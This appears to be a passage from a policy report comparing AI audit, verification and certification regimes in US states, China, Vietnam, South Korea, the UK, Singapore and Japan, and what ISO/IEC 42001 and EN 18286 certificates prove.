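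Licensed accountants meet the act's requirements on reports and independence if they follow their profession's own standards, and the state's Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. The agency can investigate other auditors, remove them from the register after giving them a chance to correct the problem, and refer the case to the Attorney General. The act itself sets no fines.

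AB 1405 covers only audits of the controls needed to comply with state law, although the Transparency Coalition describes it as a ban on all AI audits by unregistered firms. It would seem not to cover a laboratory that measures a model's accuracy for a buyer's own information, or a certifier that checks a company against an international standard that state law does not rely on. The reach of AB 1405 will therefore depend on how many California laws come to require or reward audits.

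Critics had a more basic objection, that AI auditing lacks objective standards. At a hearing reported by Citizen Portal, a website that summarises public meetings, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" and argued that a register without such standards would encourage inconsistent audits and breed distrust. Businesses have an interest in avoiding new rules, but Kuch and Kirmes made much the same point about missing methods. Registration will at least show which methods auditors claim to use, which could help the state to write standards later. The agency estimated that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

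### The audit duty in Illinois

Illinois, by contrast, requires audits without a system for approving auditors. The state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue including affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year, need an audit. Developers below that threshold must still publish information about their models. The act does not cover hospitals, employers or other deployers unless they train such models themselves.

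The developer must hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the findings. No official has to approve the choice, so the developer decides whether a candidate is competent, and the Attorney General could challenge a poor choice only afterwards.

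Under the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, a third-party auditor checks whether a developer complies with one section of the act, but does not have to test a model. A guide by the law firm DLA Piper, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), is therefore slightly misleading when it describes the act as the first state law to require third-party audits of AI models. The audited section requires the developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it handles catastrophic risks. This includes the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the protection of unreleased models against theft, and risks from the developer's own internal use.

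The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. An auditor working to this definition has no reason to look at biased hiring or missed tumours. The developer also sets its own thresholds, as it does under Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, so it could receive a good report if it chose lax ones and followed them.

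The auditor is entitled to everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. To protect secrets and security, the developer may require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions make sense for material that could help someone steal a model or build a weapon. They also make it harder for others to check the auditor's reasoning later, because the evidence stays with the developer.

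The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also explain the auditor's methods, name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports could appear well into 2028 or later.

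The developer redacts the report itself. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The act exempts unredacted reports held by officials from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some of them, but they did not say how. An official who suspects that a redaction hides a serious failure may therefore have to dispute it to see the full text.

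Under the Illinois act, a large developer that skips the audit, fails to publish a required document or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with revenue just over the $500 million threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the biggest developers the share is far smaller. The EU's maximum fines rise with a large company's turnover. Only the Attorney General can sue for the Illinois penalties. The act gives injured people no right to sue over violations, but it leaves their rights under other laws intact.

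California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose similar transparency duties on frontier developers but do not require an audit. DLA Piper calls the Illinois act the only US AI law with a third-party audit requirement, but New York City also requires third-party bias audits of hiring software. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start date gave the field about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. That may be tight, since auditors need staff who understand frontier models and have no financial stake in the companies that build them.

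### Connecticut's pilot and Virginia's study

Connecticut's legislature passed a pilot for independent verification in SB 5, then a similar one in HB 5222, which became *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026). The state's Department of Consumer Protection will run the pilot and may approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs). BABL AI, a company that sells AI audits, gives the start date under SB 5 as 1 July 2027.

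Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for the IVO model, says the state sets safety goals and the IVOs work out technical criteria for meeting them. Developers choose whether to submit their products, and those that pass receive a seal of approval and some evidence to support them in private lawsuits. A research institute at the University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent and whether to recognise other states' verifications. The results may be hard to generalise because the developers most confident of passing are likely to be the ones that volunteer. A high pass rate would therefore be weak evidence about the rest of the market.

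Virginia has not created a verification scheme, but the General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* ordered that commission to study whether a framework for IVOs would be feasible and to report by 1 November 2026. The commission had to consider whether measurable indicators of risk exist, what other states do and how much a scheme would cost. If it favoured a framework, it also had to examine licensing and which agency could manage the framework. The act did not require the commission to recommend legislation to license auditors, although the Transparency Coalition describes its task that way. The act places no duty on developers, deployers or assessors.

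### How the safe harbour disappeared

Early proposals for IVOs offered a safe harbour to developers whose systems passed an assessment. The history of SB 813 shows how much of that idea California's legislators would accept.

California's SB 813 began in February 2025 as a measure on occupational therapists' patient records. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), its author amended it on 26 March 2025, and the successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that its subject changed to AI certification. The Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organisations" to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system then injured someone or damaged property, certification would have been an affirmative defence, so a developer could have defeated the claim by proving that the system was certified at the time, even if the claimant had proved everything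 else.

After a committee hearing in April, a weaker version replaced the affirmative defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified system had exercised reasonable care, which the injured person could have tried to disprove. That person already has to prove carelessness in an ordinary negligence case, so the effect would have depended on how much extra evidence the courts demanded. Unlike the affirmative defence, the presumption would also have mattered less in a strict liability claim, where the developer's care is not normally the issue.

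Legislators removed the presumption in January 2026, when they rewrote the bill around IVOs. Under the enacted law, the fact that a company was audited to a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that its AI caused harm. A court can consider the audit and still find the company liable. The clause applies whether or not the auditor is an IVO. It does not specify which side the audit helps, so an injured person could cite a warning in the report that the developer ignored.

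Ohio's HB 628 and Minnesota's SF 4636 also proposed linking verification to protection from liability. An early version of Connecticut's SB 5, summarised by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), would have protected businesses that use AI from some claims under the state's privacy and unfair-trade laws if they followed an approved programme. It would also have given them a chance to correct violations. Fathom describes a more modest protection in Connecticut's pilot, "evidentiary support", which lets a company use its verification in court but does not by itself defeat a claim.

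Supporters of a safe harbour have a reasonable point about incentives. An assessment costs money, exposes secrets and may leave a written list of defects that a claimant's lawyer will try to obtain. If verification is voluntary and brings no legal benefit, a cautious developer may decide it is safer not to know about the defects. California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of the bill, and Fathom presents help in litigation as the market incentive to take part. A safe harbour could leave the public better off if it persuaded developers to find and fix dangerous faults they would otherwise have missed.

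That argument works only if the assessments find the faults. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview by a digital rights organisation, warns that it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend, and that experts disagree about the main risks. When an assessor wrongly approves a system that has a safe harbour, the injured person bears the loss, despite having had no say in choosing the assessor. Developers would also have a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, since its certificate would give the same protection as one from a strict certifier.

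While methods are this immature, California's rule seems the better one. A developer that commissioned a thorough audit can show it to the court, and the injured person can show what the auditor missed. But the scheme may attract few volunteers. A safe harbour would be easier to defend if it covered only claims about a narrow hazard that different laboratories could test with the same result.

### The federal draft and the dispute over state laws

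The proposed "Great American AI Act" would require large developers of frontier models to hire IVOs for audits, and the federal government would license and oversee the IVOs. This would fill the main gap in Illinois, where nobody approves the auditors, and in California, where developers don't have to hire an IVO. DLA Piper describes the Act as a discussion draft by two members of Congress, one from each party, so it has no legal force and could still change.

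Congress could also override state laws expressly, and a state rule gives way if it conflicts with a valid federal one. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the states' rules stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

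Virginia, Connecticut, Illinois and California still passed the laws described above after Trump signed the order. In September 2026, Newsom called for "robust, national regulations", while Pritzker had justified the Illinois act by citing the federal government's unwillingness to step in, as Fox-Sowell reports. Both statements are compatible with a strict federal law, but they would be much harder to reconcile with one that cancelled the state laws without replacing them. In late October 2026, the Transparency Coalition still wrote that auditors would "eventually" check compliance with federal law.

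Illinois has prepared for a federal regime. Its emergency management agency must designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that a developer can follow instead of the state's own rules. To qualify, the federal text must match or exceed the Illinois requirements on incident reporting and independent audits, and must address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way. NIST's framework would not qualify, because it does not require audits. A developer that chooses a designated federal text and then fails to meet it violates the Illinois act, so the state's Attorney General could enforce a federal standard. This provision would not protect the act if Congress expressly overrode it, but it weakens the complaint that developers would face two conflicting sets of rules.

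### The laws side by side

| Law | Covered party | Assessor | Object of assessment | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (agency rules due by 1 January 2028) | Auditors that seek IVO status; developers and deployers only if they volunteer | An IVO designated by the Government Operations Agency | Risks of an AI system or model, and possibly the company's internal controls | Suspension or loss of IVO status |
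| California AB 1405 (registration compulsory from 1 January 2029) | Anyone who offers or conducts a covered AI audit | A registered auditor | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (audits from 1 January 2028) | Developers of frontier models with revenue above $500 million | An independent third party chosen by the developer | Compliance with the act's rules on frontier AI frameworks, and internal controls | Up to $1 million for a first violation, then up to $3 million for each |
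| Connecticut Public Act 26-100, section 47 (pilot) | Developers that volunteer | One of up to five IVOs approved by the Department of Consumer Protection | AI products, against standards for reducing risk and preventing harm | None for staying out |
| Virginia chapter 426 (study due by 1 November 2026) | No company | None | None; a state commission studies whether to create a scheme | None |
| "Great American AI Act" (discussion draft) | Large developers of frontier models | An IVO licensed by the federal government | To be settled in any bill that follows | No legal force yet |

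## The United Kingdom, China and other Asian countries

China's internet regulators test public chatbots before launch and can keep them off the market. Japan's AI law requires no tests and contains no penalties. Vietnam and South Korea have binding rules but leave much of the checking to companies. The United Kingdom and Singapore encourage developers to hire outside assessors but do not require it.

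| Country | What the rules cover | Who assesses | What they test | What follows from failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Generative AI services for the public that could influence opinion | The company, then provincial and national regulators | Answers to risky questions, training data and company procedures | No filing number, so no lawful launch |
| Vietnam | High-risk systems | The developer or an outside body, depending on the system | Compliance with the law's requirements for high-risk AI | The developer may not put the system into use |
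| South Korea | High-impact uses and the most heavily trained models | Mostly the company itself | Risk management, human oversight and documentation | An order to correct the problem, then a small fine |
| United Kingdom | No general AI rules; existing rules for each sector | Sector regulators, or assessors that companies choose to hire | Depends on the sector | Depends on the sector |
| Singapore | Any system a company volunteers | The company or a testing firm | Risks the company selects, and its procedures | No legal consequence |
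| Japan | AI businesses in general | Nobody routinely | No set test | Government advice |

### China's filing procedure

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and a filing procedure. *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a guide from a consultancy that helps foreign companies file, describes most public-facing products as likely to be covered. Tools used only by a company's own staff are generally not covered, so an employer could rank applicants with an internal system without filing it.

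In China, a company needs a full filing if it develops a model, changes a model's weights or runs an open-source model itself. If its product only calls a model that another company has already filed, it can use a lighter procedure called registration. An application built on an unfiled foreign model generally doesn't qualify for registration. Many services also need a separate filing for their algorithm.

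"Filing" sounds like a notification, but officials can reject the application twice. Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a local government guide, sets out six steps:

1. The company contacts the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and obtains the form.
2. It prepares its documents, including the user agreement, privacy policy, rules for labelling training data, list of blocked keywords and test questions.
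3. It assesses its own service, writes a safety report and sets up test accounts.
4. It submits the documents and accounts to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the service. If the service fails, the company corrects the documents or adjusts the model and submits again.
6. The national CAC repeats the document review and carries out a technical review of its own. If it approves, it issues a filing number. Otherwise the company has to file again.

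The company can hire an outside firm for the assessment in step 3, according to TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024), the earlier version of the test standard. But the firm's approval doesn't replace the official reviews. The company must also supply test accounts with and without its additional content filters, so officials can see whether the model is safe without the filters.

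How long this takes varies. The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values* reported that an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou described months of trial and error in 2024. Beijing has since introduced individual guidance for applicants and cut its average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

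By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services in China had completed a filing and 955 applications had completed registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's regular public notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported totals of 748 and 435 at the end of 2025.

### What the Chinese standard tests

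The test comes from a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, which companies can in principle decline to follow. But they need a security assessment to file, and Sabio describes this standard as the current technical baseline for that assessment. Some of the companies that take the test helped draft the standard, including Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek.

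The standard lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "socialist core values" (8 risks), discrimination (9), commercial violations (5), violations of other people's rights (7), and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information (2). The first group includes promoting terrorism and violence, but also "harming the national image".

The company builds three banks of questions and updates them at least monthly. The main bank has at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others. The second has at least 500 questions the model should refuse to answer, and the third has at least 500 it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnicity, gender and health. The assessor draws random samples from these banks.

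Suppose a company tests a new chatbot, finds a problem and retrains the model. The results below are invented, but the thresholds come from the standard.

| Test | Needed to pass | First version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to 1,000 questions from the main bank, judged by people | At least 900 (90%) | 941 | 926 |
| Safe answers to 1,000 questions from the main bank, judged by software | At least 900 (90%) | 952 | 935 |
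| Refusals of 300 questions it should refuse | At least 285 (95%) | 296 | 288 |
| Refusals of 300 questions it should answer | At most 15 (5%) | 27 | 11 |
| Result | All four | Fail | Pass |

The first version fails because it refuses 9% of the questions it should answer. The retrained version passes, even though its answers are slightly less safe. To comply fully, the company must also meet requirements on its documents, labelling of generated images and videos, and training data. For example, it may not use a data source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".

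The 90% threshold is in the standard's main text. The sizes of the question banks, the samples and the refusal rates appear only in an appendix marked "for Reference", so officials have some freedom to use other methods. Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials required companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline. Those figures are at least ten times the minimums set in the 2024 document and kept in the 2025 standard.

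CAC officials also put their own questions to the models, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Communist AI?* (Davies, 2024). These are harder to prepare for than questions a company writes itself, which it can train its model to pass.

The standard sets no minimum score for each of the 31 risks, so a high overall pass rate can hide a serious fault in one of them. If 50 of the 2,000 questions in a bank concern gender discrimination, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A chatbot that gave discriminatory answers to all 25 could still score 97.5%. The standard does set a numerical threshold, whereas the EU's AI Act leaves developers to choose one.

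The standard also contains little about catastrophic risks. Under its 2024 predecessor, companies were to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself or help to create biological weapons, but the new version has no equivalent passage.

### After a Chinese filing

After receiving a filing number, the company must display it, monitor what the service generates, and assess the model again after important updates. The Interim Measures also hold the company responsible for the content as its producer, so approval is not a general defence if the service later breaks the law.

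Regulators can warn a company, order it to correct a violation within a set time and, if it refuses or the case is serious, suspend the service. They can also have foreign services blocked. A national campaign in 2026 targeted missing filings, among other things. In its first phase, the authorities acted against more than 14,000 AI products for various violations, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm 植德律师事务所. That figure suggests that regulators enforce the rules, but also that thousands of products reached the public without complying.

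The review affects what users can learn. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, a test of three Chinese chatbots, found that they strictly followed official positions on the political system and territorial claims. The standard may encourage this, because it fails models that refuse too many questions about China and treats the wrong kind of answer as "unsafe" content. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reported that some Chinese officials fear heavy regulation would leave the country's AI second-tier.

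### Vietnam's conformity assessment

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since 1 March 2026, is closer to the EU's model. The developer classifies its system as high, medium or low risk before putting it into use. Systems that could significantly harm people's lives, health or rights, or national interests, are high risk and need a conformity assessment before use and again after a significant change.

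The Prime Minister decides which high-risk systems need a certificate from a registered or recognised assessment body. For other high-risk systems, the developer may do the assessment itself or hire such a body. The law's requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, logs and human oversight, much as the EU's do. The developer may not put a high-risk system into use until it passes the assessment.

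Vietnam's law is binding in late 2026, before the EU's high-risk rules apply. Systems already operating when it took effect have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or 1 September 2027 in health, education and finance. The amount of outside checking under the law will depend on the Prime Minister's list and on whether the country has enough qualified assessors.

### South Korea's duties and deferred fines

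South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to tell people about their use of generative and high-impact AI, and sets further duties for high-impact uses and for "high-performance" models. High-impact uses include hiring, loan decisions, medical devices and transport. The company decides whether its system is high-impact, though it can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm.

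In South Korea, a company with a high-impact system must manage its risks, explain its results as far as possible, protect users, provide for human supervision and keep records of these measures. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) notes that the company need only "make efforts" to assess the effect on fundamental rights. That assessment should identify who could be affected, which rights are at stake and the likely social and economic consequences, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*. The law does not require an outside assessor for any of these duties.

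High-performance models are those trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in Illinois. Computing power alone may not qualify a model, because DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* also lists the conditions that the system uses cutting-edge technology and that its risks could significantly affect safety and fundamental rights. Developers of these models must manage risks throughout the system's life and submit the results to the ministry. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that a model can fall into both categories, for example if a bank uses a frontier model to decide on loans.

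Certification is voluntary. The act lets the government support private certification schemes and asks companies with high-impact AI to try to obtain a certificate beforehand. Public bodies must give certified products priority when they choose high-impact AI. A hospital software company therefore has more commercial reason to pay for certification if it wants public contracts than if it sells only to private clinics.

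The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The ministry can fine a company for failing to tell users about its AI or for ignoring an official order. If a company neglects risk management, the ministry would first order it to correct the problem, and could fine it only if it disobeyed. For a large developer, the order and the publicity would probably matter more than the fine.

The ministry is generally deferring investigations and these fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human-rights violations, according to the US International Trade Administration. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes official documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". That slightly overstates the legal position, because the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves, according to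 *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025). But in 2026 a company that ignored the duties without causing serious harm ran little risk of a penalty.

### The United Kingdom's plan for a profession

The United Kingdom has no general AI law and no general AI certificate. Regulators apply their sectors' existing rules, so the medicines regulator deals with AI in medical devices, the financial regulator with AI in banks, and the data protection regulator with systems that use personal information. Driverless cars have their own legislation, and the government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models. Employers can use an AI hiring tool without prior approval, but equality and data protection law apply.

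The government wants private assessors to fill some of the gaps. In September 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which aims to improve the quality of assessors' work and expand the market. The roadmap does not require developers to hire an assessor. The UK Parliament's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025), a ministerial statement, presents the plan largely as a way to build confidence in AI and promote economic growth.

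DSIT considered three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance: certifying assessors, certifying their methods, and accrediting their firms. It chose to start with assessors. The argument for this order is that a certifier needs a written standard before it can approve a method, and an accreditation body needs one before it can judge a firm's work. Few of these standards exist for AI, and a method approved now could soon be out of date. Training and ethical conduct are easier to define early, and a recognised qualification would also help with the shortage of skilled assessors.

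Starting with assessors' qualifications is sensible, but qualified assessors still need reliable tests. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 professionals and experts, who agreed that assessors need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management, but disagreed about how much of each. Some also doubted that certifying assessors would make their work more consistent. Groves and colleagues recommend separate tracks for different specialisms, since an auditor of credit-scoring software needs different knowledge from an auditor of social media.

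The roadmap promised a skills framework, an innovation fund for new methods, work on giving assessors access to the information they need, and a consortium to develop the profession. By June 2026 the consortium was under way. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, from the trade association techUK, reports that BCS, the professional body for computing, leads the work on the profession, while the National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute lead on measurement. techUK runs the industry advisory group. The planned profession will have a code of ethics, according to BCS's *Government launches roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance*.

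UKAS, the national accreditation body, has also been preparing to accredit firms that certify AI management systems, not products. The consortium has organised the work, but a buyer in late 2026 probably can't yet insist on a nationally certified AI assessor. The buyer has to examine the assessor's experience and methods directly.

### Singapore's tests and sandbox

Singapore's government launched AI Verify in 2022 as a voluntary framework and software toolkit, and a non-profit foundation now develops it. A company answers questions about its procedures, such as who oversees the system and how staff deal with errors, and supplies evidence. It can then run technical tests. The original toolkit measures fairness, robustness and explainability in models that classify or predict, such as those that score loan applications. A later tool, Project Moonshot, tests language models with standard questions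 and with prompts designed to provoke unwanted responses.

The Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which opened in July 2025, pairs companies that use generative AI with specialist testing firms, which test the whole application in its intended setting. A hospital's summarising tool, for instance, might leave out a patient's allergy even if the underlying model performs well in general. The company and the tester decide which failures matter and how to measure them. The pilot matched 17 companies with 16 testers, so it produced practical experience but no evidence about the market as a whole.

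Neither scheme protects a company from legal claims. No Singapore statute grants such protection on the basis of the results, and AI Verify sets no pass mark that a court could treat as proof of reasonable care. In the sandbox, each company helps choose its tests, so companies with similar products may choose different ones. Existing rules continue to apply in the sandbox, although regulators elsewhere use the term for programmes that relax rules for participants.

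Galvez (2026), in *AI assurance emerges as the operational backbone of AI governance*, reports that the foundation's executive director and other speakers at a Singapore summit called for accredited outside assessors and continuous checks on AI agents.

### Japan's promotion law

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which took full effect in September 2025, mainly encourages AI research and use. It created a strategy headquarters led by the Prime Minister and requires the government to draw up a national AI plan. Businesses must try to cooperate with government policy, but the act requires no assessment, certificate or registration before they release a system.

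Japan's government can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights, then give the companies involved guidance or advice. The act sets no fine for ignoring that advice or guidance. Officials can still name companies publicly, which may influence them because Japanese business culture values good relations with ministries. Penalties under Japan's other laws on privacy, copyright and product safety still apply. The act provides no certificate, so anyone assessing a Japanese system should ask the developer for its own test results.

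### Choosing between binding review and voluntary schemes

The best argument for binding review is that it reaches companies that would never volunteer. Under a voluntary scheme, a careful developer pays for tests that a careless competitor skips, and the competitor's users may be the people most at risk. A state can also demand access that a private assessor might not get, as China does with its unfiltered test accounts. China's figures show that officials can review hundreds of services a year, at least when the test is mainly questions and answers.

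China also shows the main danger: the reviewer decides what counts as harm. A democracy could use the same procedure with a different list of risks, testing chatbots for dangerous medical advice but not for political opinions. But no government yet has a comparably simple test for whether a hiring tool rejects good applicants. A compulsory test that measured the wrong thing would cost every developer money and might reassure buyers without good reason.

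Voluntary schemes are strongest while methods are still developing. Singapore's testers can try a method, find that it misses important errors and replace it the next month, whereas a regulator may need years to change a rule. Buyers can also create demand for assurance. According to techUK, investors ask for assurance evidence, insurers consider it when deciding on cover, and purchasing teams are starting to put AI governance into contracts. techUK's members include companies that would profit from this demand, but a bank that loses money when its fraud detector fails has good reason to pay for a proper test.

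That incentive is much weaker when someone else bears the loss. An employer may be satisfied with a hiring tool that saves time, even if it wrongly rejects some applicants. Voluntary assurance makes most sense where the buyer would be harmed by a failure and can judge the evidence. The case for a compulsory test is stronger where the harm falls on outsiders and a reliable test exists.

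## What an international certificate proves and where it counts

A company that sells AI in several countries would rather pass one assessment than a different one in each. It usually seeks certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023 on how an organisation manages its AI. A certificate from an accredited certifier is reasonable evidence that the company has an AI management system and uses it. It is not a finding about any one model, and it does not satisfy the EU's AI Act.

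### What the auditor examines

The standard applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, according to its scope as reproduced in iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*. Both a hospital and the developer that supplies its software can therefore seek a certificate. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, give named people responsibility for it, assess risks, and consider how its systems could affect individuals and society. It must also audit itself, and senior managers must review the results.

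An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data quality, suppliers and the stages of a system's life. The organisation decides which it needs and explains any omissions in a document called a statement of applicability. Two certified companies may therefore have different controls, and a buyer can ask for the statement to see which ones a supplier uses.

Suppose an auditor visits a company that makes a customer-service chatbot. The company's procedure requires a fairness test before each release. The auditor asks for the records of a few releases and finds no test for March. This is a nonconformity, which the company has to correct. The April record shows that the chatbot gave worse answers to people writing in imperfect English, and that a manager accepted the result under the company's own risk criteria. The auditor may have no grounds to object, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit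 on that difference. The auditor also doesn't normally run the chatbot to check whether the test was sound.

The certificate covers only the scope printed on it. A large company can have one division or office certified, then advertise itself as "ISO 42001 certified" while selling a product that a different division built.

### Three years of audits

Certifiers of management systems follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets a three-year cycle that begins with a two-stage audit. In stage 1, the auditor reads the company's documents and decides whether it is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, the auditor interviews staff and examines records to see whether people follow the procedures.

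If the auditor finds a major nonconformity, such as a required process that doesn't exist, the company must correct it and the certifier must verify the correction before issuing a certificate. If the certifier can't verify the correction within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2. For a minor nonconformity, the company only needs an acceptable plan to fix the problem.

The certifier then returns at least once each calendar year, and makes its first surveillance visit within 12 months of the decision to certify. These visits cover part of the management system, and a recertification audit covers all of it again before the certificate expires. The company must tell the certifier about changes that could seriously affect the system, and the certifier can make an extra visit at short notice, for example after a complaint.

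An AI developer could replace its main model several times in the year between audits, and the certificate would remain valid as long as the developer followed its own process for making such changes.

### Who checks the certifiers

Accreditation bodies can use ISO/IEC 42006 to judge certifiers (iTeh Standards, *ISO/IEC FDIS 42006*, 2025), including whether they understand AI. The standard adds to the requirements of ISO/IEC 17021-1 for bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2025). BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that it includes specific criteria for the competence of the certifier's staff because this is a new certification market.

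ISO published 42006 in July 2025, 19 months after 42001, so the earliest 42001 certificates came from certifiers that nobody had assessed against the finished 42006. Some of those certifiers were probably excellent, but a buyer looking at an early certificate should ask whether the certifier has since been assessed against 42006.

To check that a certificate is accredited:

1. Read the scope, and see whether it includes the company, office and activity behind the product.
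2. Look for the name of the certifier and the symbol of an accreditation body. A certificate without the symbol is probably unaccredited.
3. Find the certifier in the accreditation body's own directory, and confirm that its accreditation is current and covers 42001. A certifier may have accreditation only for other standards, such as ISO 9001 on general quality management.
4. Check that other accreditation bodies recognise this one, and for this kind of certificate.
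5. Ask the certifier whether the certificate is still valid. Under 17021-1, it has to answer.

### Does the certificate satisfy the AI Act?

Only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of compliance with the EU AI Act, and ISO/IEC 42001 isn't one. Vendors and consultants sometimes suggest that a 42001 certificate shows compliance. The idea has some basis, since Article 17 of the Act requires developers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, and much of what 42001 requires would belong in one.

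The EU could have adopted 42001 for this purpose. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states a preference for international standards, with new European ones where the international text does not match the Act. According to *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a newsletter post by adamleonsmith on the European alternative, the AI Office indicated in May 2024 that 42001 was not fully aligned with the Act. Buyers may still see the label "EN ISO/IEC 42001", because the European standards bodies have drafted a European edition. "EN" shows only that European standards bodies have adopted a text as a European standard, which doesn't give it legal effect under the Act.

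The European alternative is EN 18286 (prEN 18286 in draft). According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision. Comparisons that describe it as a draft with no legal effect are out of date.

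ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation use AI responsibly "in pursuing its objectives", and legal requirements are among the things the organisation must consider. By contrast, the October 2025 draft of the European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), defined quality as compliance with the regulatory requirements. It noted that this differs from ISO 9001, where quality includes meeting customers' expectations. Under the draft's definition, a hiring tool that satisfied employers but broke the law would not be a quality product.

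That difference affects what the company has to do. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) lists requirements for monitoring after sale, reporting serious incidents, controlling changes and managing the supply chain, and guidance on consulting people about their fundamental rights. A company certified to 42001 may already do some of this, but its processes have to meet the Act's duties, including the deadlines for reporting incidents. Annexes in the European standard map its clauses to those of 42001 and ISO 9001, so a certified company can reuse what fits. The draft also allowed a company to build the requirements into an existing quality system, such as a medical device maker's.

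CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286 as one part of a broader suite of standards, so a developer that follows EN 18286 still has to show that the system itself meets Articles 9 to 15.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | EN 18286 | Annex VII assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
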